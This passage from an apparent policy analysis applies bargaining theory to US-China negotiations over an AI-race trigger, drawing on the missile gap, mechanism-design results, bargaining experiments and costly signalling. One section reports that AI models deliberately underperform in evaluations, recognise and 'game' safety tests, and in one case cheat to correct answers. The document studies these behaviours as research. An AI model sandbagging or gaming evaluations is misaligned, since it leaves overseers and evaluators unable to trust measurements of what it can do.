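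- A rival that is behind and claims to be close gains 0.3 in better terms and loses 20c from early obligations.
- A close rival that claims to be behind gains 20c from late obligations and loses 0.3 in worse terms.

Both lies break even when c is 0.015, but c may differ between the two types.

| Monthly cost if B is behind | Monthly cost if B is close | Gain from overstating when behind | Gain from understating when close |
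|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 0.020 | 0.020 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.020 | 0.010 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If obligations burden both types equally, heavier obligations stop a rival that is behind from overstating its capability but give a close rival a reason to understate its own. For neither type to gain by lying, the burden of a month of obligations must be at least 0.015 for a rival that is behind and at most 0.015 for a close one.

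It is hard to say whether real obligations would meet that condition. Early limits might do more harm to a rival that is behind, because they would hold it in an inferior position. But a month of research is probably worth more to a close rival, whose AI systems already do almost half the work, and inspectors there would have more secrets to see. If obligations do hurt a close rival more, each type may want to pass for the other. With only two types, this could not last, because A could infer the opposite of every claim. With many possible levels, claims would probably bunch in the middle, and A would learn very little from a report of 30 or 35 percent. The regulator in Lewis and Sappington's model has a similar difficulty, and its best policy treats a whole range of firms in the middle alike.

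The temptations also offset each other only if B is held to its claim. If B can say 45 percent to get good terms and then report that progress has slowed, it loses nothing by overstating. The treaty should therefore record the level each side declares and measure its obligations from that level. A trigger that binds both sides at once weakens this offset for a follower, because the leader's progress will usually determine when the trigger is reached, whatever the follower has claimed.

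### The missile gap

The best-known case of a state overstating its capability in the nuclear age began in 1957, when the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October. Over the next few years the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. Many Americans believed their country had fallen behind, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960.

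The Soviet Union had deployed only a handful of intercontinental missiles. American satellites began photographing Soviet territory in August 1960, and in September 1961 US intelligence cut its estimate of Soviet launchers from 50–100 to 10–25. The next month Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, told the public that American nuclear forces were far stronger than the Soviet Union's.

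Khrushchev was behind and wanted concessions, especially over Berlin, so he exaggerated his missile force, as the theory predicts. People believed him partly because Sputnik had proved that the Soviet Union could build a powerful rocket, and he used that to support claims about how many it had. A state could do the same with AI by releasing one excellent model, which would be little evidence of how much of its research was automated.

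The Western powers stayed in Berlin despite the Soviet bluff, and fear of Soviet missiles helped to speed up the American missile programme. A state that understates its capability hopes to avoid provoking its rivals in this way. Satellites eventually exposed the bluff by photographing launch sites, but they cannot show what share of research AI systems do.

### What AI developers claim and what testers find

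No state has published a figure for its own AI research automation, so the nearest evidence is what companies say about their models. The latest US government evaluation of a Chinese model is of GLM-5.3, which the Beijing company Z.ai released on August 14, 2026, according to NIST, the US standards agency. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published the evaluation on September 17. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report its main finding, that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) for cyber tasks. In *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai claims that the model got the top result on a test of finding software vulnerabilities and more than doubled its predecessor's scores at exploiting them. Z.ai and CAISI therefore both describe the model as strong on cyber tasks.

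Z.ai and CAISI were further apart on the previous model, GLM-5.2. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability roughly between that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) put it significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on a private test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent on that test, and Opus 4.8 scored 61 percent. Both models scored about 91 percent on a public set of graduate-level science questions.

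CAISI found a similar gap for DeepSeek V4, another Chinese model. It matched American models that were about two months old on the developer's own scores, but only a model that was about eight months old on CAISI's tests, some of which are private. The six-month difference is almost as large as the American lead, which Finke put at about seven months.

None of this shows that the companies invented their results. CAISI reproduced both of the Z.ai scores that it checked. A developer can give a flattering impression with true scores by choosing the tests, particularly if its model may have seen the questions in training. A score can also mislead without anyone intending it. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests by the security company Irregular in which the model got some answers right by cheating.

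CAISI belongs to one of the two governments that would be negotiating, so China could fairly ask for a second opinion. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-owned China Daily, puts the gap between the two countries' best models at around 3 percent. That may be consistent with a gap of several months, because months of progress may add only a few points on a test where every leading model scores above 90 percent.

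These comparisons are weak evidence of how a government would behave in talks. Z.ai, a listed company since January 2026, has customers and shareholders to impress, whereas a government near a trigger may prefer to seem less capable than it is. Exaggeration is also easier to detect from public evidence than understatement. Anyone can test an open-weight model against its developer's claims, but a state that understates its capability gives outsiders no high score to check.

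### Whether testers can detect deliberate underperformance

A developer can make a model look weaker with very little effort. CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai in its mathematics tests, and the scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it. A developer that wanted to understate its model's capability could withhold such a prompt. It could also train the model to do badly when it recognises a test. Researchers call deliberate underperformance in tests "sandbagging", a word Slantchev also uses for a strong state pretending to be weak.

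Deliberate underperformance is difficult to detect. In an exercise that the UK's AI Security Institute published in December 2025, one team trained some models to underperform under certain conditions, and another team tried to identify them but could not do so reliably. Studying the models' answers failed when a model imitated a weaker one well, and examining the models' internals worked only some of the time. The most dependable way to recover a model's full ability was to train it briefly on correct examples of the task. But this sometimes also improved models that had not been trained to underperform, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been underperforming deliberately.

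Models may also behave differently in tests without being told to by their developers. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that within a few months Chinese models had gone from almost never recognising a test to doing so nearly as often as American ones. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional. A low score could therefore come from a state's deception, the model's own behaviour or a real lack of ability, and each would call for a different response from the other side.

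Retraining a model requires access to its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and a state would be very reluctant to give a rival that access. Even with full access, inspectors could test only the models the state showed them. A state that wanted to understate its capability could submit last year's model and keep its best one secret.

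## Calculating when bluffing prevents agreement

A state that cannot check its rival's claims still has to propose terms. In the running example, if A offers generous terms, it may give away part of its lead to a rival that was bluffing, but if the terms are tough, a rival that was telling the truth may walk out. A can work out which risk is worse, and the answer depends on how likely it thinks each type of rival is.

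### The gamble in a final offer

Let q be the probability A assigns to B being behind. Each side again loses 0.1 by racing, and A makes one offer that B can only accept or refuse. As before, both types of rival accept x = 0.6, only a rival that is behind accepts x = 0.9, and A gets 0.4 from racing a close rival. A has no reason to demand anything between 0.6 and 0.9, because a close rival would refuse it and a rival that is behind would have accepted 0.9.

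- Demanding 0.6 gives A 0.6 for certain.
- Demanding 0.9 gives A 0.9q + 0.4(1 − q), which simplifies to 0.4 + 0.5q.

A does better with the tough demand when q is above 0.4. Talks then fail whenever B is close, so the probability of a race is 1 − q.

A small change in q can sharply raise the risk of a race. If A puts q at 0.39, it offers 0.6 and there is no race. If a new intelligence report raises q to 0.41, A demands 0.9 and the chance of a race jumps from zero to 59 percent. As q rises further, the risk falls because a close rival becomes less likely. The risk is therefore highest when q is just high enough for A to demand 0.9.

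Political scientists call A's problem the risk–return trade-off. By raising its demand from 0.6 to 0.9, A gains 0.3 if B is behind, which is the gap between the two values of p. It loses 0.2 if B is close, which is the two sides' total cost of racing. If d stands for the gap, A gambles when qd is greater than (1 − q)(a + b), or

q > (a + b) / (a + b + d).

With the example's numbers, the cutoff is 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. If each side's costs double to 0.2, the cutoff rises to 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. A wider gap lowers it. With d at 0.6 and the original costs, A would gamble as soon as q passed 0.25.

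The doubled costs also show that states may fail to agree even when there is a deal both types would accept. Any x from 0.6 to 0.7 is such a deal, but if A thinks B is behind with a probability of 0.7, A does better to demand everything (x = 1) and accept a 30 percent chance of a race.

With only two types, A either plays safe or takes the whole risk. Suppose instead that p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 0.8, and racing again costs each side 0.1. A's best demand is then 0.7, and B refuses it one time in three. Fey and Ramsay show in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* that, in a model of this kind, A's offer avoids all risk only if the total costs are at least as large as the spread of p, here 0.3.

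This assumes that A can make a final offer and stick to it. If B refuses 0.9, A learns that B is close and would now prefer to offer 0.6. A rival that is behind would expect this, so it would also refuse 0.9 and wait for the better terms, unless it would lose more than 0.3 by waiting. *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere, 2000) describes the same problem for a trade union that does not know how much a firm can pay. The faster the union can revise its demands, the less it can extract, and in the simplest models strikes become very short. But the paper also cites a result that long disputes can persist, however quickly offers follow one another, when one side's secret affects what the deal is worth to the other. B's capability is such a secret, so bluffing may lead to months of racing before a deal rather than prevent one altogether.

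### Whether any mechanism could guarantee a deal

The bargaining may fail because A makes the demand. B could propose terms instead, the two could exchange drafts for a year, or a mediator could take over. Economists call any such set of rules a mechanism, and they use the revelation principle to study all mechanisms together. Under this principle, any outcome that a negotiation can produce could also come from a simpler procedure, in which each side reports its type to a neutral party under rules that make honesty its best choice. If no such procedure can guarantee a deal, then no negotiation can.

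The best-known result of this method is a theorem that Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite published in 1983. A seller and a buyer each know privately what an object is worth to them. If the buyer's lowest possible value is above the seller's highest, a fixed price between those two values always works. If the possible values overlap, neither trader can be sure that a sale is worthwhile. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no mechanism can then bring about every worthwhile sale unless it forces somebody to take part or an outsider puts in money.

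Ausubel and colleagues prove this by adding up the payments. For honesty to be each trader's best policy, the mechanism must in effect pay both the buyer and the seller the whole gain from the sale, which is twice what the sale produces. Entry fees could cover the shortfall, but they cannot exceed what the least eager trader expects to gain. Suppose the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so that the average gain is one sixth. A seller who values the object at 1 expects no gain, and neither does a buyer who values it at 0, so the fees must be zero and the mechanism is short by one sixth on average.

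In that case, no mechanism can achieve more than 84 percent of the possible gains. One way to reach that limit is for both traders to name a price at the same time and split the difference if the buyer's is higher. Both misstate what the object is worth to them. A seller who values it at 0.30 asks for 0.45, and a buyer who values it at 0.50 bids about 0.42, so they miss a sale that would have gained them 0.20 in total.

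A government that values the early benefits of a race enough would prefer racing to any terms its rival could accept. If neither government knows whether the other has this preference, the theorem applies to a trigger. The governments are then in the same position as the seller and buyer whose values overlap, and some worthwhile agreements will fail under any rules. The theorem does not apply directly to Fearon's model, because everyone in it knows that fighting is costly and that some deal is better.

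Even when there is certainly a deal both sides would accept, it may be impossible to guarantee that they reach it. Fey and Ramsay studied crisis bargaining with the same method but added a condition that suits sovereign states, which is that either side can reject a settlement at any stage, even after learning something from the offer. Their results depend on what the hidden information is about.

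Suppose everyone knows that B is close, so p is 0.5, but only B knows whether racing would cost it 0.1 or 0.4. B accepts demands of up to 0.6 in the first case and up to 0.9 in the second. A's final offer is the same gamble as before, with the same cutoff of 0.4. But a neutral party could solve the problem by proposing x = 0.5, the known value of p. This works at every value of q, because racing is certain to cost each side something, so both prefer the proposal to a race whichever cost B has.

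When the secret is B's strength, no such proposal is always available. If B is behind, A would do better in a race as well as in a deal, so A's minimum rises with q. A mechanism that guarantees a deal must satisfy these conditions:

- Both types of B must expect the same terms. With no risk of a race, a report of one type costs nothing more than a report of the other, so B will always report whichever type gets the better terms.
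- A close rival must accept those terms, so x can be at most 0.6.
- A must accept them without learning which type it faces. A race is worth 0.7q + 0.4(1 − q) to A, or 0.4 + 0.3q, so x must be at least that.

The last two conditions can both hold only if 0.3q is at most 0.2, so q can be at most two thirds. In general, q times the gap in p can be at most the total cost of racing. Fey and Ramsay prove the corresponding result for any number of types and for secrets on both sides. They show that some mechanism with voluntary agreements can rule out war if and only if costs are at or above a critical level.

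The table compares this limit with the risk that A takes when it makes a final offer.

| q (probability that B is behind) | Risk of a race after A's final offer, costs of 0.1 each | Can some mechanism guarantee a deal? | Risk of a race after A's final offer, costs of 0.2 each | Can some mechanism guarantee a deal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0% | Yes | 0% | Yes |
| 0.5 | 50% | Yes | 0% | Yes |
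| 0.6 | 40% | Yes | 40% | Yes |
| 0.7 | 30% | No | 30% | Yes |
| 0.9 | 10% | No | 10% | Yes |

The guarantee disappears when A is nearly sure that B is behind, even though a race is then less likely. A expects to do well in a race, so it demands terms that reflect this. If B is actually a close rival, it cannot accept those terms, and it has no way to prove that it is close.

Used cars have the same feature. Suppose a car is equally likely to be worth any amount from nothing to $10,000 to its seller, who alone knows the figure, and is always worth 50% more to the buyer. Every sale would be worthwhile. But the price would have to be $10,000 to attract every seller, and the average car is worth only $7,500 to the buyer. Ausubel and colleagues show that in a case like this no mechanism produces any sales. Talks about a trigger are more promising, because an agreement would spare both sides the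 losses from racing.

### What a mediator could add

A mediator can help most at the middle values of q in the table. At q = 0.5, A's own final offer would carry a 50 percent risk of a race, but a mediator could propose any x between 0.55 and 0.60 and both sides would prefer it to racing. The mediator would need no secret information or enforcement power. Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020), in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, call it striking that, in theory, a mediator can improve the chances of peace while knowing less than the parties do.

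However, A has a reason to reject mediation. At q = 0.5, its tough demand is worth 0.65 on average, while the mediator can offer at most 0.60. The same is true at every q above 0.4, the point where A starts to prefer the tough demand. A would therefore accept mediation only if it could not make a credible final demand or if somebody compensated it. B might avoid the problem by proposing terms first. If both types of B propose x = 0.58 at q = 0.5, A learns nothing from the proposal and prefers it to a race, which would be worth 0.55.

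When q is above two thirds, a mediator who can only listen and propose cannot guarantee a deal, but one who brought money could. Fey and Ramsay calculate the smallest outside subsidy that makes a guarantee possible, which equals the shortfall in the parties' costs. At q = 0.9, this is 0.27 − 0.20, or 0.07. The third party would have to pay it every time to prevent a race that had only a 10 percent chance of happening, so it would break even only if a race would cost it 0.7, seven times what a race costs either contestant. A country that feared a catastrophic accident might expect a race to cost it that much. Otherwise, it is more sensible to accept some risk and design the terms to keep it small, which is the purpose of menus of terms.

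A guaranteed deal also has a political drawback. Every type must expect the same terms, so a state that really is close gets nothing extra for it. Fey and Ramsay show that stronger types expect to do better than weaker ones if and only if there is some chance of war. A government that insists on terms that reflect its true position, but cannot prove that position, must therefore accept some risk of a race.

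### When both sides have secrets

So far only B has had a secret, but A would have one too, since B cannot see inside A's laboratories either. Suppose A's unreleased systems are equally likely to be better or worse than B thinks, and that this raises or lowers A's chance of winning by 0.1. A's average chance of winning is unchanged. But if its systems are better, A now expects a race to be worth 0.5 + 0.3q, while a close rival still accepts at most 0.6. A guarantee is therefore possible only if q is at most one third, half the earlier limit.

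Agreement fails because each side compares itself with an average opponent. At q = 0.5, a strong A puts its chance of winning at 0.75. A close B, which does not know that A is strong, puts its own chance at 0.5. Both estimates are correct given what each side knows, but they add up to 1.25. The excess of 0.25 is more than the 0.2 that the two sides would save by not racing.

Historians and political scientists call this mutual optimism and have long treated it as a cause of war. Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, argued that it cannot cause war if both sides are rational and war requires both to prefer it, because each side learns from the other's willingness to fight. In the example, when a strong A sees that B also wants to race, it should infer that B is close and lower its own estimate from 0.75 to 0.6. B should infer that A is strong and lower its estimate from 0.5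 to 0.4. The estimates now add up to 1, and any deal between 0.5 and 0.7 suits both.

Slantchev and Tarar (2010), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation for War*, replied that this proof depends on the unrealistic assumption that one state can impose peace on another that would rather fight. In a longer version of the paper, they also object that the terms of peace in such models cannot depend on what the states do during the crisis. They think optimism leads to war through the risk–return trade-off, in which a state that is optimistic enough makes a demand that a strong opponent refuses. Slantchev and Tarar (2011) point out that game theorists had already been studying this mechanism under the name of war due to incomplete information.

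Part of the disagreement is over what counts as mutual optimism. When only B has a secret in the example, A gambles because it is hopeful that B will accept 0.9, which could be called optimism but is hardly mutual. The more important disagreement is over who can stop a fight. With AI, A fairly clearly cannot end a race by declining to take part, because B's laboratories would carry on, so Slantchev and Tarar's assumption fits better. Fey and Ramsay's later article on crisis bargaining, in which either side can resort to force on its own, also finds that private information about strength can make some risk of war unavoidable.

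Their earlier argument still contains useful advice. A government that finds its rival surprisingly willing to walk out should ask what the rival knows. But it should not automatically conclude that the rival is ahead, because if walking out reliably earned better terms, a rival that was behind would walk out too.

These limits may be too pessimistic for AI because the calculations assume that the two sides' secrets are independent. Ausubel and colleagues note that fully efficient trade may be possible when the secrets are correlated. Both states' laboratories read the same published research and many use similar methods, so A can probably infer something about B's rate of automation from its own. How much it can infer depends on how far each side relies on ideas and chips that the other does not have.

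### Evidence from experiments and strikes

These models are hard to test on governments because nobody can observe what each side believed. Experimenters can avoid this problem by assigning the private information themselves. In *An Experimental Analysis of Strikes in Bargaining Games with One-Sided Private Information*, Forsythe, Kennan and Sopher (1991) had pairs of people divide a sum of money, or "pie". One player knew its size, and the other knew only how likely each size was. Camerer, Nave and Smith (2019) report in *Dynamic Unstructured Bargaining with Private Information* that the pie had two possible sizes and that the players could send each other any messages they liked. A failure to agree counted as a strike.

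The theory predicts when strikes should occur from the ratio of the smaller pie to the larger. If this ratio is less than the probability of the larger pie, strikes over the small pie can be efficient, meaning that no other rules would help one player without hurting another. With hypothetical pies of $2 and $6 and even odds, the ratio is one third, which is below one half, so strikes can be efficient. With pies of $4 and $6, the ratio is two thirds, so they cannot. The ratio works like A's cutoff. In the version of the running example where B's costs are secret, a deal saves the two sides either 0.2 or 0.5, so the ratio is 0.4.

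Forsythe and colleagues compared treatments on either side of this line and found it very helpful in explaining when strikes happened. Their subjects differed considerably in altruism and willingness to take risks, which the theory ignores, but the main conclusions still held.

Camerer and colleagues ran a larger test with 110 people at two California universities. The pie was a whole number of dollars from 1 to 6, each equally likely. In each of 120 rounds, a new pair had ten seconds to agree on the uninformed player's payment by moving markers on a screen, and both got nothing if they failed. The theory allows more than one outcome, so they worked out two predictions, one that gives priority to avoiding unnecessary strikes and one that gives priority to equal shares.

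| Pie | Predicted deals, efficiency first | Predicted deals, equality first | Actual deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 40% | 29% | 42% |
| $2 | 60% | 43% | 48% |
| $3 | 80% | 57% | 54% |
| $4 | 100% | 71% | 69% |
| $5 | 100% | 86% | 73% |
| $6 | 100% | 100% | 81% |

Deals became more common as the pie grew, as both versions of the theory predict. If talks over small pies never failed, a player with $6 could claim to have $1 and pay the other player as if that were true. Because of this incentive to bluff, a player who really has $1 loses some deals, much as a close rival does in talks about a trigger. Yet people failed to agree about 19 percent of the time over the largest pie, where neither version predicts any failures. More than half of all deals came in the last two seconds, so some pairs may have run out of time.

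Students bargaining over a few dollars in ten seconds differ greatly from two governments with months to talk, but the form of the talks seems to matter. In the studies Camerer and colleagues review, where both players had secrets, people who could meet face to face or exchange messages freely disagreed less often than theory predicted. When each could make only a single offer, disagreements were more common and the theory's predictions were surprisingly accurate. The risks in the table for A's final offer are therefore probably more realistic for an ultimatum than for long negotiations.

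Labour disputes provide evidence from bargaining with more at stake. Strikes occur in 10 to 20 percent of contract negotiations, according to the research that Ausubel and colleagues survey. One economist used swings in a firm's share price to estimate how uncertain its union was about what the firm could pay. In American data, strikes were more frequent and lasted longer where the swings were greater. The cutoff would suggest this pattern, since a wider gap between the possible types makes a tough demand more tempting. The average American strike lasted about 40 days, which is longer than the simplest models can easily explain.

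### The Washington conference

The Washington Naval Conference opened in November 1921 to limit battleships and other large warships, and during the talks one side learned the other's minimum terms. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, proposed that the United States, Britain and Japan hold tonnage in the ratio 10:10:6. Japan's delegates insisted on 7. Japanese naval planners thought they needed at least 70 percent of the American fleet's tonnage to defend the western Pacific.

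Herbert Yardley's small American codebreaking office, later known as the Black Chamber, was reading the cables between Tokyo and the delegation. On November 28 the Japanese government told its delegates to avoid a clash with the United States. They could come down to 6.5 and, if they had no choice, to 6, provided they got limits on fortifications in the Pacific. Hughes held out for 6. Japan accepted in December in return for a freeze on new fortifications at many Pacific bases, including American bases in Guam and the Philippines.

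The treaty let the United States keep 525,000 tons of these ships and Japan 315,000. The ratio Japan had asked for would have given it 367,500 tons, which is 52,500 more, or one and a half battleships of the largest size the treaty allowed.

The running example suggests two readings of the case. If A could read B's instructions, it would demand 0.9 from a rival that was behind and 0.6 from a close one, and both would accept. At q = 0.5, this would remove a 50 percent risk of a race and raise A's expected payoff from 0.65 to 0.75. B would lose nothing, because A would have demanded 0.9 anyway. At q = 0.3, A would have demanded only 0.6 without the intercept, so there would be no risk of a race to remove. The intercept would only let A take another 0.3 from a rival that was behind. Nobody knows for certain which reading is closer to 1921. Without the cables, Hughes might have pressed for 6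 and seen the talks collapse, or he might have settled for 6.5.

The cables revealed what Japan would accept, which is more useful to a negotiator than an estimate of its strength. Warships were easy to count, so Japan's strength was hardly secret. Intelligence about AI research is likely to be less direct and less reliable, and unreliable intelligence can make a race more likely. Suppose A initially puts the probability that B is behind at q = 0.3 and would demand 0.6. If B is behind, A's analysts report this correctly 80 percent of the time, but if B is close, they wrongly report that it is behind 30 percent of the time. When they report that B is behind, q rises to about 0.53 and A demands 0.9. Using the analysts raises the overall chance of a race from zero to 21 percent. A would still want to hire them, because its expected payoff rises from 0.60 to 0.63.

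## Making a true claim believable through costly signals and demonstrations

A rival that is close but isn't believed has to choose between bad terms and a race. To prove it is close, it must do something that a rival pretending to be close would not or could not do. Economists studying job applicants first worked out how great a sacrifice such an act must involve.

### What a signal has to cost

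In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) imagined an employer who can see how much education applicants have but not how productive they are. Half the applicants would produce 1 for the employer and the other half would produce 2. Each unit of education costs the less productive group 1, in money and effort, and the more productive group 0.5. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units of education and 1 to everyone else.

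- A less productive applicant would gain 1 in pay and spend y* on education, so it isn't worth studying if y* is above 1.
- A more productive applicant would also gain 1 but spend only half of y*, so it is worth studying if y* is below 2.

Any y* between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups, even if the education teaches nothing useful. If education cost both groups the same, they would all make the same choice.

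Signalling can also be wasteful. If nobody could signal and the groups were equal in size, the employer would pay everyone the average, 1.5. With y* at 1.5, the more productive applicants prove their ability and earn 2, but they spend 0.75 on education. That leaves them with 1.25, less than they would get if nobody could signal.

Suppose A and B split the gains from any deal evenly. A proposes x = 0.8 if it thinks B is behind and x = 0.5 if it thinks B is close.

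- A close rival gets 0.5 if A believes it. If A doesn't, B refuses the 0.2 on offer and races, which is worth 0.4. Being believed is worth 0.1.
- A rival that is behind gets 0.2 if A knows the truth and 0.5 if A thinks it is close. Being believed is worth 0.3.

A signal separates a close rival from one that is behind only if sending it lowers the close rival's payoff by at most 0.1 and the other's by at least 0.3. This condition is harder to meet than Spence's, because his two groups gain equally from being thought productive, while here a bluffer gains three times as much from being believed as an honest rival does. The honest rival gains less because it can always fall back on the race if A doubts it. B could not prove its claim simply by throwing money away, since a sum large enough to deter a bluffer would be more than an honest rival gains from being believed.

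The condition is easier to meet when a race would be more damaging. If racing does 0.2 of damage to each side instead of 0.1, being believed is worth 0.2 to a close rival and still 0.3 to one that is behind, so the signal only has to cost a bluffer one and a half times what it costs a close rival.

It is hard to think of suitable signals. B could move a third of its human researchers to other work for a year, which should hurt its research less if its AI systems do 45 percent of that research than if they do 20 percent. But if each person at a more automated laboratory directs a large team of AI systems, losing that person could hurt the laboratory more, and the signal would fail.

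The calculation also depends on A sharing the gains. If A makes a final offer instead, it will demand 0.6 once B has proved it is close, leaving B with 0.4, exactly what the race is worth to B. A close rival then gains nothing by being believed, so it won't accept even a small loss to signal. A rival that is behind would still gain 0.3 from a successful bluff.

A can lose from its own bargaining power here. If B is as likely to be close as not, A's best final offer without a signal is worth 0.65 to A on average. Suppose A promised to demand only 0.55 if B proved it was close, and B could prove this easily. A would get 0.55 half the time and 0.9 the other half, or 0.725 on average. But once B had given its proof, A would be tempted to break its promise and demand 0.6. A should commit itself to the terms for each case before asking for proof, which is close to offering B a menu.

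### Sinking costs and tying hands

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two main ways states can make a signal costly. A state *sinks costs* when it pays upfront for something, such as mobilising troops, and cannot recover the money. It *ties its hands* when it ensures that backing down later would hurt it, for instance by making a public threat that voters would punish it for abandoning. Sinking costs is signalling in the strict sense, whereas *International Institutions* (Martin 2010) associates tying hands with commitment.

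A state can show how much it wants something by incurring sunk costs. Suppose a rival will drop a demand if it is convinced that its opponent cares enough to resist. If getting rid of the demand is worth 0.5 to a determined government and 0.2 to a half-hearted one, spending 0.3 to convince the rival is worthwhile only for the determined one. The signal works because the honest government has more to gain from being believed than the bluffer does. When the secret is capability, the bluffer has more to gain, so an expensive summit or new data centre is weak evidence of how close a state is to the trigger.

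A state that ties its hands can reveal what it would do if its demands were refused. Suppose B announces that it will walk out unless it gets half, and its government would be humiliated if it then accepted less. If B is a close rival, it loses nothing by announcing this, because it would walk out anyway. If B is behind but makes the same announcement, and A offers the usual 0.2, B must either accept humiliation or race for a payoff of 0.1. If humiliation would lower its payoff by at least 0.1, B does best to race, and it ends up 0.1 worse off than if it had been honest.

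That is a small loss compared with the 0.3 that B gains if A gives in. B gains on average from bluffing unless A calls the bluff at least three times in four. But whenever A challenges a rival that really is close, the two race and each loses 0.1. Tied hands would deter bluffing better if a race were much worse for the weaker side.

In Fearon's model, leaders who signal by tying their hands or by sinking costs never back down when challenged. They do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war. Fearon found it puzzling that real leaders sometimes bluff, since the reasoning that rules out bluffing in the model seems plausible.

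Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues from Cold War crises that states avoid tying their hands because they want to be able to stay out of the wrong war. If so, a government is unlikely to stake its survival on a public promise to race. Negotiators should expect statements that leave a way out, and should not treat this as proof of a bluff.

### Showing peaceful intent

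A state may also need to prove that it would keep an agreement. The political scientist Andrew Kydd studied how costly signals can reassure two states that distrust each other. One state makes a concession before it knows whether the other will reciprocate. In Kydd's model, trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

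Kydd applied the model to Mikhail Gorbachev at the end of the Cold War. In December 1988 Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. A government could spare those tanks unless it planned to attack Western Europe.

To show that it will honor a trigger agreement, B might stop its largest training runs for three months before A has promised anything. Suppose stopping lowers B's payoff by 0.05 if it means to keep the agreement, because it expects to slow down soon anyway, but by 0.25 if it means to cheat, because it gives up progress it was counting on. If A's signature is worth 0.1 to an honest B and 0.2 to a cheat, only the honest B will stop, even though the cheat has more to gain from the treaty.

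Trying to reassure another state can make it harder to prove capability. If B shows that it is close, it gets better terms, but it also shows that it would be dangerous if it cheated. If B holds back to seem peaceful, A may conclude that B has little capability to show. B may therefore have to demonstrate a system and then visibly refrain from using it for research.

### How people respond to costly signals

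Real receivers may not respond to a costly signal as the theory assumes, by working out which types of sender could have sent it and updating their beliefs. *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (Quek 2016) reports three experiments in which some players could pay to back up a threat. Players randomly assigned high resolve were more likely to pay, as the theory predicts. But their opponents did not give way as the senders expected, even after seeing them pay.

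Even threats that cost nothing deterred 51 percent of receivers in the online experiment and 56 percent in a laboratory experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020), which reports these results, adds two kinds of cost to Fearon's. *Instalment costs* must be paid in the future whatever happens, like the upkeep of a foreign military base. *Reducible costs* are paid now, but the sender recovers some of them if it carries out its threat. For example, during the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy evacuated military families from the American base at Guantanamo, which was disruptive but would have made a war less costly for the United States.

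Quek tested all four kinds in December 2017 on 1,707 American adults. They read that one country had threatened war over territory, and that the threat carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly". They then rated from 0 to 6 how likely the country was to carry out the threat.

| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
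| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For the first three kinds, a low cost made a threat no more convincing than no cost. Scores fell slightly, but the drop could have been chance. Quek links this to Fearon's suggestion that a half-hearted signal may reveal a lack of resolve. High instalment costs did not make threats clearly more convincing than costless ones either, perhaps because people discounted future payments. Only reducible costs made a threat more credible at both low and high levels.

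A state could use reducible costs in talks about a trigger by preparing for a race, perhaps by stockpiling chips or protecting its data centres against sabotage. These preparations make its claim more believable partly because they lower the remaining cost of racing and so give it less reason to make a deal. If B is close and has already incurred half of its racing cost of 0.1, it will accept no x above 0.55, and the bargaining range shrinks from 0.4–0.6 to 0.4–0.55.

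Receivers can also put too much trust in signals that take effort to send. Bradley (2024), in *Real-effort and Communication*, found that people trusted promises more often when the promises took more effort to send, although the senders were no more trustworthy. When asked directly, the recipients did not say they expected higher-effort promises to be more reliable. However, in laboratory experiments, Yoder and Haynes (2020) found strong support for Kydd's model of reassurance.

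Results from students and online volunteers may not apply to foreign ministries. Quek cites a study in which a sample of elites responded to costly signals much as the general public did, which makes the results somewhat more relevant. At the least, a government that sends a costly signal should explain what made it costly and why a bluffer would not have sent it, since its rival may not work this out unaided. It should also avoid token gestures.

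### Evidence and the unravelling argument

A bluffing state with enough to gain will send almost any costly signal within its means, but it cannot demonstrate a capability it lacks. If state A's experts set a hard research problem and watch state B's AI systems solve it overnight, they learn something about what B can do that does not depend on B's motives.

A demonstration shows only the minimum that B can do. B cannot demonstrate that it is unable to do something, because it could be failing on purpose. Demonstrations therefore help A guard against B overstating its capabilities much more than against B understating them.

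If B can prove its claim, it may do so without being asked. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed why a seller who can prove the quality of a product will usually do so, an argument known as unravelling. Suppose B's AI systems do 10, 20, 30 or 40 percent of its research, each with equal probability, and B's terms improve by 0.1 for every 10 percentage points that A credits it with.

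1. If B says nothing whatever its level, A assumes the average, 25 percent. A rival at 40 would rather prove it.
2. A now knows that a silent rival is at 30 or below, and assumes 20. A rival at 30 would rather prove it.
3. Silence now suggests 15, so a rival at 20 also comes forward.
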